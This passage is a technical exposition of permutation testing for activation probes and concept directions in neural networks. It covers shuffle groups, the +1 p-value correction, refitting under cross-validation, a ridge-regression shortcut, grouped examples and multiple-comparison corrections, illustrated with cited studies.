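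The test's validity depends on the set of shuffles. Hemerik and Goeman (2014), in *Exact testing with random permutations*, require the reorderings to form a group. This means that the set must include leaving the labels unchanged, a reordering that undoes each one in the set, and the result of applying any two in succession. The set of all reorderings meets these conditions, but the set of "balanced" shuffles does not. For the apology data, a researcher might require every fake concept set to contain exactly 6 apologies and 24 controls, so that a real difference between the sets cancels out. But two such shuffles in a row can produce a fake set with 7 apologies, which is not balanced. Hemerik and Goeman cite earlier work showing that balanced shuffles reject true null hypotheses too often.

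### Where the added 1 comes from

The 1 in the numerator and the 1 in the denominator both stand for the true labelling, which is itself one of the equally likely labellings. Many researchers leave it out and report $b/B$, on the view that they are estimating the p-value they would get from infinitely many shuffles. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, show what this costs. Without ties, $b$ is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to $B$ under the null hypothesis, so

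$$P\!\left(\frac{b}{B} \le \alpha\right) = \frac{\lfloor B\alpha \rfloor + 1}{B+1},$$

where the half-brackets mean rounding down. At a threshold of 0.05, the false positive rate is 9.5% with 20 shuffles, 5.9% with 100 and 5.1% with 1,000. The estimate $b/B$ is unbiased, and yet using it as a p-value gives an invalid test.

Hardly anyone would notice this problem in one test with 1,000 shuffles, but it matters when researchers run many tests. Phipson and Smyth give the example of testing 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each. Even if no gene differs between the groups, about 30 will get a p-value of exactly zero, and correcting for multiple tests leaves those zeros unchanged. A scan over thousands of concepts and dozens of layers would have the same problem.

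$(b+1)/(B+1)$ is slightly too large when the shuffles can repeat one another or reproduce the true labelling. Phipson and Smyth calculate the exact p-value for two groups of five, which have only 252 labellings. With 100 shuffles and $b = 0$, the exact value is 0.0080, while the formula gives 0.0099. The apology data have so many labellings that the exact value and the formula's value are indistinguishable. Hemerik and Goeman consider the original proof of the formula incomplete because it treats shuffled data as fresh draws from the null distribution. Shuffled data are draws from the rearrangements of one observed data set, which is why the proof needs the group condition. Hemerik and Goeman's own proofs fill this gap without changing the formula.

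### An exact case with eight sentences

When the sets are small, the researcher can use every labelling instead of a sample. Ronald Fisher envisaged this approach when he described permutation tests in 1935, and Meyer Dwass examined random subsets of the labellings in 1957.

Return to the eight held-out sentences from the section on AUC, with apologies at ranks 8, 7 and 5 and an AUC of 0.933. The direction came from other sentences, so the eight scores stay the same whatever labels the eight sentences carry. There are $\binom{8}{3} = 56$ ways to choose which three count as apologies. These are the ones with the highest AUCs:

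| AUC | Ranks of the three "apologies" | Labellings with at least this AUC | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.000 | 8, 7, 6 | 1 | 0.018 |
| 0.933 | 8, 7, 5 | 2 | 0.036 |
| 0.867 | 8, 7, 4 or 8, 6, 5 | 4 | 0.071 |
| 0.800 | 8, 7, 3 or 8, 6, 4 or 7, 6, 5 | 7 | 0.125 |

Two labellings reach 0.933, so $p = 2/56 = 0.036$. The 56 labellings already include the true one, so adding 1 is unnecessary. This is the exact Mann-Whitney test, which statistical software provides under that name.

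The p-value is one-sided, so it counts only high AUCs. This suits a concept direction because the direction is meant to score apologies higher than controls, and an AUC of 0.067 on new sentences would not support that. A two-sided test would also count the two labellings at the other extreme, giving a p-value of 4/56, or 0.071.

With only 56 labellings, the p-value must be a multiple of 1/56. At a significance threshold of 0.05, the test rejects only for the top two rows of the table, so its false positive rate is 3.6%. Ties make a permutation test stricter still, and accuracy produces many ties. If the probe's threshold lies between ranks 4 and 5, the balanced accuracy is 90%, but four labellings reach that figure, so $p = 0.071$. With the same scores, a threshold between ranks 6 and 7 gives a p-value of 6/56, or 0.107, and one between ranks 5 and 6 gives 16/56, or 0.286. Hemerik and Goeman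 describe a randomized p-value that breaks ties by chance. It makes the false positive rate exactly equal to the significance threshold, but two analysts with the same shuffles may reach different conclusions.

### Keeping the direction or refitting it

In the eight-sentence example, the researcher shuffled only the test labels and kept the direction fixed. This version of the test takes little computation, and it suits a researcher who already has a particular direction and wants to know whether it separates new examples.

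Kwon, Somaiya and colleagues (2026), in *MegNIST, A Benchmark for Non-Invasive Inner Speech Decoding*, used a permutation test on brain recordings. A volunteer silently repeated the digits zero to nine while magnetic sensors recorded his brain activity. A small neural network trained on 10,000 trials correctly identified the digit in 22.6% of 1,000 trials from a later recording run, where guessing would give 10%. Kwon and colleagues kept the network's 1,000 predictions fixed and shuffled the true digits 100,000 times, which required no further training. The shuffled accuracies had a median of 10.0% and a 99th percentile of 12.2%. None reached 22.6%, so the p-value was 1/100,001.

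The result concerns one of ten networks that Kwon and colleagues trained with different random seeds. They wanted a typical one, but four were equally close to the median on the validation data, so they broke the tie using accuracy on the test data. The shuffles didn't repeat this step, but it can hardly have affected a result this far from chance, since they picked a middling network rather than the best one.

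The version that takes less computation leaves less data for the test. With the single split described earlier, only 6 apologies and 24 controls remain, and the AUC has to reach about 0.72 for the p-value to drop below 0.05. Even if the layer encodes apologies well, the AUC may fall short because of an unlucky fit or too small a test set.

The slower version refits the direction after every shuffle. Its p-value is for a test of the whole procedure, that is, whether fitting and scoring on these data gives a better result with the true labels than with random ones. Golland and Fischl (2003), in *Permutation Tests for Classification*, applied this version to brain imaging. They trained linear support vector machines to distinguish 50 patients with Alzheimer-type dementia from 50 healthy people by the thickness of the cerebral cortex. For each combination of training and test set sizes, they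 relabelled the people 10,000 times and ran 1,000 random train-test splits for each relabelling, for a total of ten million fits.

When Golland and Fischl trained on 40 people and tested on 10, 20 or 40 others, accuracy was 70%, 71% and 71%, with p-values of 0.17, 0.05 and 0.007. The p-value fell because a classifier trained on random labels is less likely to score well by luck on a larger test set. In a second experiment, they had only 15 brain scans of a person looking at faces and 15 of the same person looking at houses. Training on 20 scans and testing on six gave 93% accuracy with a p-value below 0.05. They point out that a low p-value can come from a large difference and few examples or from a small difference and many. Their p-values omit the added 1, but with 10,000 shuffles this changes them by at most 0.0001.

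Under cross-validation, the researcher has to refit the classifier after every shuffle of the labels. The useless classifier described earlier, for example, had leave-one-out scores that put every apology below every control, for a pooled AUC of 0. If the researcher keeps those 150 scores and only shuffles the labels attached to them, the shuffled AUCs gather around 0.5, and an AUC of 0 looks like overwhelming evidence for a reversed direction. Refitting after every shuffle reproduces the bias, so the shuffled AUCs are all 0 too and the test correctly finds nothing unusual.

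Braun measured a milder form of this in simulations with no real effect. A test that bootstrapped the questions but kept the fitted probe had a false positive rate between 3.0% and 8.7% at a threshold of 0.05. The permutation test with refitting had a rate between 2.0% and 2.5%, which is stricter than necessary.

The same choice arises in *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (2021), where the test statistic contains weights estimated from part of the data, much as a score depends on a fitted direction. A "half-permutation" shuffles only the labels outside that part, while a "full-permutation" shuffles all of them and recomputes the weights. Both control the false positive rate in samples of any size. The half-permutation requires less computation, and its power is easier to analyze mathematically.

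For the apology data, with 30 concept sentences, refitting the direction under cross-validation is usually better because every sentence contributes to the test. Keeping the direction fixed makes more sense when new sentences are plentiful or when the vector itself will be used, for instance as a monitor.

### A shortcut for ridge regression

With five folds and 9,999 shuffles, refitting the probe each time requires 50,000 fits, including those for the true labels. The nested cross-validation described earlier, with 32 layers and five penalties, would require 40 million. Nearly all of this computation is unnecessary for one kind of probe.

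Ridge regression treats the labels as numbers, $+1$ for concept and $-1$ for control, and fits them by least squares with a penalty. Let $X_{-k}$ hold the 120 training activations outside fold $k$, after subtracting their average, and let $y_{-k}$ hold their labels. The probe minimises

$$\lVert X_{-k} w - y_{-k} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2 .$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$w = (X_{-k}^\top X_{-k} + \lambda I)^{-1} X_{-k}^\top \, y_{-k} .$$

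Apart from its length and the scaling of $\lambda$, this is the regularised Fisher direction that Sadeghi and Becker used.

Now let $X_k$ hold the 30 held-out activations, minus the same training average. Their scores are $X_k w$, and a standard identity moves the inverse to the other side of $X_{-k}^\top$:

$$s_k = \underbrace{X_k X_{-k}^\top (X_{-k} X_{-k}^\top + \lambda I)^{-1}}_{A_k} \; y_{-k} .$$

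The matrix to invert now has 120 rows instead of 4,096. More importantly, $A_k$ contains no labels. Placing the five matrices $A_1, \dots, A_5$ in one 150-by-150 matrix $\Pi$, with zeros wherever two sentences share a fold, gives all the held-out scores at once:

$$s = \Pi y .$$

After a shuffle, the held-out scores of the refitted probes are exactly $\Pi y^{(b)}$, where $y^{(b)}$ is the list of shuffled labels. The researcher computes $\Pi$ once, and each shuffle then takes only one matrix-vector product. For the apology data that is 18,000 multiplications, so 9,999 shuffles take about 180 million, which a laptop finishes in a fraction of a second. For a larger design with 2,000 examples, 24 layers and 1,000 shuffles, Braun estimates around $10^{11}$ operations, or seconds on a laptop.

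Treder (2018), in *Cross-validation in high-dimensional spaces*, gets the same scores from one fit to all the examples. Let $H$ be the matrix that converts labels into the fitted values of that fit, $\hat{y} = Hy$. Statisticians call it the hat matrix because it puts the hat on $y$. If $H_{kk}$ is the block of $H$ for the sentences in fold $k$, then

$$y_k - s_k = (I - H_{kk})^{-1} (y_k - \hat{y}_k).$$

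Treder proves this by updating a matrix inverse, but there is a shorter proof. Suppose we fit the probe without fold $k$ and let $s_k$ be its predictions for that fold. If we then replace the fold's true labels with $s_k$ and refit on all the examples, the probe doesn't change, because it already fits the added examples perfectly. Its predictions for the fold are therefore both $s_k$ and $\hat{y}_k + H_{kk}(s_k - y_k)$, and rearranging gives the formula. In Treder's tests on simulated data and brain recordings, using the formula was up to 10,000 times faster than retraining, depending on the ratio of dimensions to examples. When there are more dimensions than examples, the formula needs a penalty. Without one, the probe reproduces all 150 labels and $H$ is the identity matrix, so $I - H_{kk}$ is zero and can't be inverted.

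The shortcut works only if $\Pi$ does not depend on the labels. Scaling the activations is fine because it doesn't use them. Stratified folds are a problem because the researcher used the true labels to put 6 apologies in each. The simplest remedy is to shuffle the labels within each fold, which keeps 6 examples labelled as apologies in each and still allows about $7 \times 10^{28}$ labellings. The penalty $\lambda$ must also be fixed in advance, or the researcher can compute one $\Pi$ for each candidate penalty and take the best AUC in every run, whether the labels are true or shuffled.

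Logistic regression and support vector machines have no such shortcut because their scores aren't linear in the labels. Braun chose ridge regression for this reason, and lists as an open question whether the two kinds of probe rank layers in the same order. The choice of probe matters less for the p-value. The null hypothesis doesn't involve a classifier, so a small p-value from a ridge probe is evidence against it even if the researcher later uses an SVM. A large p-value is less informative about other probes, since an SVM might have detected a difference that ridge regression missed.

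### How many shuffles to run

Too few shuffles don't invalidate the test, but they make it blunt. The p-value can't fall below $1/(B+1)$, so a test at the 0.05 threshold needs at least 19 shuffles to reject anything, and a test at 0.001 needs 999. The p-value also varies from one set of shuffles to another. If infinitely many shuffles would give $p$, the result from $B$ of them has a standard error of about

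$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{B}} .$$

| Shuffles | Smallest possible p-value | Standard error when p is 0.05 | Fits with five folds and no shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 0.01 | 0.022 | 500 |
| 999 | 0.001 | 0.007 | 5,000 |
| 9,999 | 0.0001 | 0.002 | 50,000 |
| 99,999 | 0.00001 | 0.0007 | 500,000 |

Numbers like 999 are convenient because, once the observed result is counted with the shuffled ones, 5% of the total is a whole number, so the false positive rate can be exactly 5% if there are no ties. A p-value of 0.04 from 999 shuffles has a standard error of 0.006, so a second run with new shuffles could land above 0.05. Using 9,999 shuffles would have been better here, but the researcher has to choose the number beforehand, because adding shuffles until the p-value drops below 0.05 makes a false positive more likely.

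The floor on the p-value causes the most confusion when many results share it. In *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces*, Zhao (2025) wrote 636 sentences, scored them on a scale from despair to serenity, and trained ridge probes to predict the scores from each of five representations: the outputs of four sentence-embedding models, which turn a sentence into a single vector, and the activations at layer 24 of a language model. For each of 200 shuffles, Zhao refitted the probes on 20 train-test splits. All five representations got $p = 0.00498$, or 1/201, the smallest p-value possible with 200 shuffles.

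Their actual performance differed considerably, with the probes explaining from 63% to 79% of the variance in the scores on held-out sentences. The five p-values can't be used to rank the representations, because each shows only that none of the 200 shuffles did as well as the true scores. Running more shuffles would lower the smallest possible p-value for all five but might never separate them. The p-value of 0.00001 in Kwon and colleagues' experiment is smaller than Zhao's 0.005 because the experiment used about 500 times as many shuffles, so it doesn't indicate a stronger effect. To compare representations, the researcher should use the explained variance or the AUC, with an estimate of how much each would vary from sample to sample.

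Zhao had also chosen layer 24 by searching for the layer that best reflected the scores, but did not repeat that search for each shuffle. The omission is unlikely to matter here, because 78% of the variance was explained at that layer and the shuffled results were close to chance, but it could matter a great deal for a direction with an AUC of 0.62.

### A second null hypothesis

*Permutation Tests for Classification* (Golland et al., 2005) analyses the label-shuffling procedure mathematically. Researchers were already using the procedure extensively in computational biology and medical imaging. The paper links it to the Rademacher average, which measures how well a family of classifiers can fit random labels and limits how far a classifier's training error can differ from its error on new data.

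Ojala and Garriga (2010) describe two permutation tests in *Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance*. The first shuffles the labels to test whether the classifier has found a real difference between the classes. The second keeps the labels and shuffles the features within each class to test whether the classifier uses dependencies between the features.

For the apology data, the researcher shuffles the first dimension's 30 values among the 30 apologies and its 120 values among the 120 controls, then does the same for each of the other 4,095 dimensions independently. Every dimension keeps its average and spread in both sets, but the dimensions no longer vary together within a set. The researcher then refits and scores the probe, and repeats the whole procedure to count how often the shuffled data give a result at least as good as the original.

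In Haufe and colleagues' two-channel example, the best filter uses the second channel to cancel noise in the first. After shuffling within classes, the two channels no longer share noise, so the second channel becomes useless and the best achievable correlation with the label drops from 0.92 to 0.83, the correlation for the first channel alone. A small p-value in Ojala and Garriga's second test would show that the classifier relied on this kind of cancellation.

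A large p-value is harder to interpret. Suppose 100 dimensions all carry the same noisy signal of whether a sentence apologises. Averaging them in the real activations doesn't reduce the noise, because they share it. The within-class shuffle gives each dimension its own noise, so averaging cancels most of it and the classes separate better in the shuffled data than in the real data. The p-value is then close to 1 even if the real direction works well. This could easily happen when dimensions are strongly correlated. The second test also depends on the coordinate system. Rotating the activation space changes which numbers the researcher shuffles, and so can change the p-value, whereas a label-shuffling test of the difference of means gives the same result after rotation.

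## Grouped examples and searches over many layers or concepts

The permutation test described so far treats the 150 apology sentences as 150 separate observations. That assumption fails for many data sets because their examples come in groups, such as tokens from one prompt, paraphrases of one template, answers to one question or recordings of one patient. Members of a group resemble one another for reasons unrelated to the concept, so free shuffling, which moves labels between individual examples regardless of group, can give badly wrong p-values.

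### Ten prompts with 15 tokens each

Suppose the researcher has only ten prompts, two of them apologies, and records the activations of 15 tokens from each. That makes 30 concept activations and 120 control activations, the same numbers as before. Let the direction come from other data, and let $\rho$ be the share of the scores' variance $\sigma^2$ that comes from differences between prompts. The average score of one prompt then has variance

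$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{15}\right) = \frac{\sigma^2}{15}\,(1 + 14\rho).$$

The mean of fifteen independent tokens would have variance $\sigma^2/15$. The 150 tokens are therefore equivalent to only $150/(1+14\rho)$ independent tokens, and this number falls to ten, the number of prompts, as $\rho$ approaches 1.

Free shuffling scatters the "concept" labels over all ten prompts, so the differences between prompts mostly cancel out of the shuffled results. They don't cancel out of the real result, because every token in a prompt has the same label. For normally distributed scores and a test of the difference between the two average scores, this has the following effect at a threshold of 0.05:

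| Variance between prompts | Equivalent independent tokens | False positive rate of free shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 150 | 5% |
| 10% | 63 | about 15% |
| 50% | 19 | about 29% |
| 90% | 11 | about 35% |

The problem is worse when the direction is fitted on the same tokens. Ordinary five-fold cross-validation puts tokens from every prompt in both the training and the test folds. A probe can then learn to recognise the two apology prompts by their subject matter, and it would do equally well if any other two prompts were labelled "concept". Shuffling labels freely across tokens gives tokens from the same prompt different labels, so the shuffled AUCs fall to about 0.5 and the real one looks highly significant.

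Shuffling the labels of whole prompts solves both problems, but there are only $\binom{10}{2} = 45$ ways to choose two prompts out of ten, so the p-value can't fall below 1/45, or 0.022, however many tokens the researcher records from each prompt. With 20 prompts, four of them apologies, there would be 4,845 ways to assign the labels.

### Keeping groups whole in cross-validation

In grouped cross-validation, all members of a group go into the same fold, so no held-out example has a close relative in the training set. As a control, *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) compared two models fine-tuned on random splits of data unrelated to honesty. A probe had an AUC close to 1, although it should have found little difference between the models. Some activations were exact or near duplicates, and ordinary folds had split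 them between the training and test sets. Keeping each cluster of duplicates in one fold removed this leak.

When a group contains both labels, splitting it between the training and test sets can push accuracy below chance. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) uses pairs of nearly identical inputs, one in which the supplied text conflicts with what the model learned in training and one in which it doesn't. With pairs split at random, a probe at layer 8 had an accuracy of 24%, because a held-out input tended to get the label of its near-copy in the training set. Accuracies from such a split can't be used to choose a layer. Keeping the pairs together raised the accuracy at layer 8 to 56%, and the best layer reached about 88%.

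*Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) describes probes trained to predict which of two replies people prefer. Splitting related examples between the training and test sets made one probe's accuracy too low and another's too high. The first probe scored replies individually. For 74% of its test replies, the other reply in the pair was in the training set, and its accuracy was 21.75%. The second probe used the difference between the two replies' activations, and each pair contributed both that difference and its negative. A linear probe without an intercept that classifies a difference correctly also classifies its negative correctly, so test differences whose negatives were in the training set were easy to classify. This probe's reported accuracy was 84.5%.

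Grouping doesn't always change the result. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), the AUC of probes that detect corrupted reasoning differed by at most 0.003 between ordinary folds and folds that kept all variants of a problem together, in each of five models. The only way to know this was to run the grouped version. It also helps to search for duplicates, since the obvious groups may not be the right ones. *bioLeak* (2026) found near-identical gene-expression profiles, probably from the same patients, in different medical studies, so holding out a whole study didn't guarantee independent test data.

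### Shuffling within groups, between groups and within pairs

Grouped folds make the AUC more trustworthy, but the shuffles used to calculate the p-value must also account for the groups. *Permutation inference for the general linear model* (Winkler, Ridgway and colleagues, 2014) gives rules for brain imaging, where one person often contributes several measurements. If the labels vary within a group and its members are otherwise interchangeable, the researcher shuffles labels only within that group. If every member has the same label, the researcher shuffles the labels of whole groups.

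Suppose each of the 30 apologies comes from a different template, along with four sentences from that template that don't apologise. Each shuffle then picks one of the five sentences in every template as the fake apology. Shuffling labels freely across templates would usually be too strict. Every template contributes one apology and four controls, so differences between templates cancel out of the real difference of means, but they add noise to the freely shuffled differences. If templates account for half the variance of scores along a fixed direction, free shuffling lowers the false positive rate from 5% to about 1%, and the test loses power.

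| Data | Shuffle | Possible labellings |
|---|---|---|
| 150 unrelated sentences, 30 of them apologies | All labels freely | $3.2 \times 10^{31}$ |
| 30 templates, each with one apology and four controls | Labels within each template | $5^{30} \approx 9.3 \times 10^{20}$ |
| 30 pairs of one apology and one control | Swap labels within pairs | $2^{30} \approx 1.1 \times 10^{9}$ |
| 10 prompts of 15 tokens, two of them apologies | Labels of whole prompts | 45 |

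Winkler and colleagues require groups to be the same size before a test can swap whole groups. Prompts with different numbers of tokens don't meet this requirement. Averaging each prompt's token activations gives one activation per prompt, although averages over fewer tokens are noisier.

For matched pairs, swapping two labels is the same as flipping a sign. Let $d_i$ be the activation of apology $i$ minus that of its matched control. The difference of means is the average of the 30 vectors $d_i$, and a shuffle replaces it with

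$$\frac{1}{30}\sum_{i=1}^{30} \varepsilon_i d_i, \qquad \varepsilon_i = +1 \text{ or } -1 \text{ with equal probability}.$$

The squared length of this vector is $\frac{1}{900}\sum_{i,j}\varepsilon_i\varepsilon_j\, d_i \cdot d_j$. The researcher can compute the 900 dot products once and reuse them for every shuffle, without going back to the 4,096-dimensional activations. Sign flips also suit comparisons between two layers measured on the same people or examples. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) compared two layers of a language model by taking each participant's difference in accuracy between them and randomly flipping the signs of these differences 10,000 times.

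*Same Evidence, Different Target* (2026) describes a related scheme for probes with four labels and examples grouped by scenario. Each shuffle picks a random renaming of the four labels for each scenario and applies it to all of that scenario's examples, so examples that shared a label still share one. With two labels, this means either swapping all the labels in a group or leaving them alone.

Winkler, Webster and colleagues (2015), in *Multi-level block permutation*, measured how ignoring groups affects the false positive rate. They simulated 36 people in nine families and tested for a relation between two unrelated traits. Free shuffling had a false positive rate of 10.4% when both traits ran strongly in families, but about 5% when either trait was independent of family. Restricting the shuffles to preserve family structure kept the rate at 5% in both cases. Free shuffling also appears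 to have produced false positives in real data from 518 people, many of them siblings. It linked body size to the area or thickness of four small patches of the cerebral cortex, and all four findings disappeared under restricted shuffling.

Restricted shuffling can reduce statistical power when there are few groups. Winkler and colleagues treated 15 independent observations as five groups of three and found that shuffling only within groups reduced power from 48% to 35%. With the family structure of the 518 people, power fell by only about one percentage point.

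Restricting the shuffles may also narrow the question being tested. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) correlates several metrics with the transfer scores of 21 models. One metric, ANC, had a correlation of 0.84, with a p-value of 0.0001 under free shuffling and 0.405 under shuffling within model families. ANC may distinguish model families but not the models within a family, though with so few models the restricted test could easily miss a modest relation. Another metric, ILO, had a within-family p-value of 0.014.

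### Pocket residues in 1,820 proteins

In *One Mistake, Three Layers*, Rahimimovassagh, Brown and colleagues (2026) combined restricted shuffling with a search over layers. They studied Boltz-1, a network that predicts the structure of proteins together with the molecules that bind to them. They fitted a probe at each of its 48 layers to predict which residues, the building blocks of a protein, line the pocket where another molecule binds. They used 1,820 proteins and held out 534 of them for testing.

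Only about one residue in 15 lines a pocket, so the performance measure was the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots the share of flagged residues that belong to the pocket against the share of pocket residues found. A random ranking scores about the share of all residues that line a pocket, here 0.065 to 0.079.

They shuffled the pocket labels 100 times among the residues within each protein, so every protein kept the same number of pocket residues. They applied the same shuffles at all 48 layers and refitted the probe each time, which took 4,800 refits for each set of features. The threshold for each layer was the 96th lowest of its 100 scores from shuffled labels, which a new null score would exceed with probability at most 5/101. The thresholds ranged from 0.083 to 0.097 across the groups of proteins and hardly changed with depth.

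They divided the proteins into four groups, according to whether the protein family and the pocket shape resembled structures available before the network's training cutoff. They had planned to compare the groups by the layer at which the information first appears, but the real scores exceeded the threshold at all 48 layers in every group, so this comparison couldn't distinguish them. The groups did differ in signal strength, with the median score peaking at 0.609 for familiar pockets in unfamiliar families and at only 0.270 for unfamiliar pockets in familiar families.

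Pocket residues lie close together, and neighbouring residues may have similar activations. Shuffling residues freely within a protein could therefore still make the thresholds somewhat too low. This is unlikely to account for the main result, since even the weakest group scored more than twice its random baseline at the first layer.

Rahimimovassagh and colleagues also used the shuffled data to check rules for deciding when a signal has appeared. They compared each shuffled run with thresholds computed from the other 99 and counted how often each rule gave a false alarm anywhere in the network.

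| Consecutive layers required above threshold | False positive rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 68–71% |
| 2 | 22–32% |
| 3 | 12–17% |
| 4 | 5–9% |
| 5 | 4–7% |

A rule that requires high scores at three layers in a row can still mistake chance for a signal, because neighbouring layers have similar activations and a high score that occurs by luck at one layer tends to recur at the next. In a simulation with 65 layers and a weak signal that began at layer 20, the three-layer rule placed the start of the signal at layer 1, while a five-layer rule placed it correctly at layer 20.

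### Comparing the best layer with the best shuffled layers

A rule that accepts any layer above its own threshold tests the best layer as if it were the only one. With 48 independent layers, it would give a false alarm in $1 - 0.95^{48}$, or 91%, of null data sets. The observed rate is about 70%, which is what roughly two dozen independent layers would give. Correlation between layers lowers the false alarm rate, but the rate is still far too high to ignore.

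The maximum-statistic method corrects for the search by repeating it in every shuffle. Let $T_\ell$ be the AUC at layer $\ell$ with the true labels and $T_\ell^{(b)}$ the AUC there after shuffle $b$. The researcher applies each shuffle to all layers at once and keeps only the best result, $M_b = \max_\ell T_\ell^{(b)}$. The corrected p-value for layer $\ell$ is

$$p_\ell = \frac{1 + \#\{b : M_b \ge T_\ell\}}{B+1}.$$

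For the best layer, this is an ordinary permutation test whose statistic is the highest AUC at any layer, so the earlier proof applies. The best layer has the smallest corrected p-value. Therefore, if no layer carries information about the labels, the probability that any layer gets a corrected p-value of 0.05 or less is at most 0.05.

The 5% limit on false alarms also holds for uninformative layers when other layers encode the concept. A false alarm occurs only if the highest-scoring uninformative layer exceeds a threshold set by maxima over all layers. That threshold is at least as high as one set by maxima over the uninformative layers alone, which would already limit the error rate to 5%.

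Suppose a search covers 32 layers, and each layer's shuffled AUCs are roughly normal with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.06. One layer chosen in advance needs an AUC of about 0.60 to be significant. The maximum-statistic threshold would be about 0.68 if the 32 layers were independent, and about 0.60 if they were identical. Using the same shuffle at every layer preserves the actual correlation between layers, so the threshold accounts for it without a separate estimate.

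In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) applied the method to a much larger search. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation as a combination of features from a large learned dictionary, only a few of which are active at a time. They searched Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, for features that were more active in one set of answers than in another. One set held 1,633 answers that used words like those in philosophy of mind, in response to open-ended questions such as what fascinates the model. The other held 1,994 answers to practical requests, such as a recipe for tomato soup.

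They shuffled the answers between the sets 200 times and each time recorded the largest difference in average activation among about 32,000 features. These maxima averaged 1.43, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 3.34. No shuffle reached the observed maximum of 31.55, so $p = 1/201$, or about 0.005. The feature they study most closely had a smaller difference, 11.87, which is also far above the interval.

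However, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen shuffled the answers individually, although they came from only 40 prompts with 100 answers each. If the answers to each prompt were identical, shuffling whole prompts would make the null distribution about nine times wider, and its upper end would be near the observed 31.55. Real answers vary, so the widening would be smaller and the result would probably still be significant. There are about $1.4 \times 10^{11}$ ways to divide 40 prompts into two equal groups, so a whole-prompt test would have been feasible.

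Taking the maximum across layers also requires statistics on a comparable scale. In the same model, the size of the top feature grew from 2.0 at layer 12 to 29.1 at layer 24, so the deepest layers would dominate a maximum of raw differences. The test would remain valid but would rarely detect anything in early layers. AUC largely avoids this problem. For other statistics, the researcher can standardize each layer's results using the mean and standard deviation of its true and shuffled results combined. The researcher can also record the smallest p-value instead of the largest statistic, but Winkler and colleagues warn that the coarseness of permutation p-values can then reduce power considerably.

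Any step that uses the labels to choose the candidates should be repeated for every shuffle. *GLOW* (2026) tests brain regions that its algorithm assembles from the data, so it assembles a new set of regions for each shuffle before taking the maximum over them.

The nested cross-validation described earlier is another way to handle the search. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) uses it to choose the layer and the penalty, and gets an average AUC of 0.881 over 50 splits. A permutation test of that average needs no further correction, but it doesn't show which layers are significant.

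### Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg

The Bonferroni correction, the simplest for $m$ tests, compares each p-value with $\alpha/m$. The probability of at least one false alarm is at most the sum of the individual probabilities, $m \times \alpha/m = \alpha$, regardless of how the tests depend on one another. But the threshold does not adjust for correlation between the tests. In the example with 32 layers, it corresponds to an AUC of 0.68 even if all the layers are identical.

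Bonferroni correction also increases the number of shuffles a permutation test needs, because the p-value from $B$ shuffles can't be smaller than $1/(B+1)$. At a threshold of 0.05/32, rejecting any null hypothesis takes at least 639 shuffles. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) uses a threshold of 0.01/120 with its permutation tests, which requires at least 11,999. For Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's 32,000 features, Bonferroni would need about 640,000 shuffles, while the maximum-statistic method needs only 19 to reach 0.05 for any number of features.

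Holm's procedure gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni and rejects at least as many hypotheses. It compares the smallest p-value with $\alpha/m$, the next with $\alpha/(m-1)$, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. *Refit the Probe* (2026) applies it to eight tests, each comparing the effect of removing a direction from a network with the effect of removing each of 500 random directions. The smallest possible p-value was 1/501, which is still only 0.016 when multiplied by eight.

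Rahimimovassagh and colleagues chose 18 comparisons between their groups of proteins before seeing the results, then corrected for all 18 with Holm's procedure. Nine remained significant, and all nine showed lower scores for unfamiliar pockets in familiar families. Correcting only for the comparisons that looked promising would have understated how many were tested.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls a different quantity, the expected share of false discoveries among all discoveries. The researcher sorts the p-values as $p_{(1)} \le \dots \le p_{(m)}$, finds the largest $k$ for which

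$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q,$$

and accepts the first $k$ results. If $q$ is 0.05, no more than 5% of the accepted results should be false on average, provided the tests are independent or positively related in a suitable sense. The brain study with sign flips used this procedure across 416 regions for each pair of layers.

That guarantee suits a survey of many concepts, where a few errors in a long list do little harm. It is less suitable for a claim that a particular layer encodes apologies, because that layer might be one of the errors. Braun separates these cases by fixing one statistic in advance for each model and benchmark, so no correction across layers is needed, and recommends Benjamini-Hochberg across models or benchmarks.

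### 112 bird concepts with 25 shuffles each

*Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) is an early case where the number of shuffles limited what the tests could establish. Crabbé and van der Schaar argued that concept examples may form several clusters, such as stripes on tigers and stripes on zebras, which a single plane can't separate from the controls. They therefore replaced the usual linear classifier with a support vector machine that can draw curved boundaries.

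The experiments used networks that classify handwritten digits, heartbeats and photographs of birds. The digit and heartbeat experiments had four concepts each, and the bird experiment had 112, such as the colour of a wing. For each concept, a curved classifier and a linear one were trained on 200 examples with the concept and 200 without, then tested on 100 others. The curved classifiers were clearly more accurate, especially in the deeper layers, and averaged 93% at the bird network's penultimate layer.

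Crabbé and van der Schaar assessed significance with 100 shuffles per concept for digits and heartbeats, but only 25 for birds because the activations had so many dimensions. All the classifiers had p-values below 0.05 except those for some bird concepts at layers Mixed5d and Mixed6e. Those classifiers also generalised poorly. They suggested that identifying the harder concepts takes a deeper network.

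With 25 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/26, or 0.038, and the next is 0.077, so every significant bird concept must have had the smallest value. A Bonferroni threshold for 112 concepts is 0.05/112, or 0.00045. Reaching it takes at least 2,239 shuffles per concept, so no bird concept could have passed, however well the classifier worked. For the digits and heartbeats, the smallest possible p-value was 1/101, or 0.0099, which is below the threshold of 0.0125 for four concepts at one layer.

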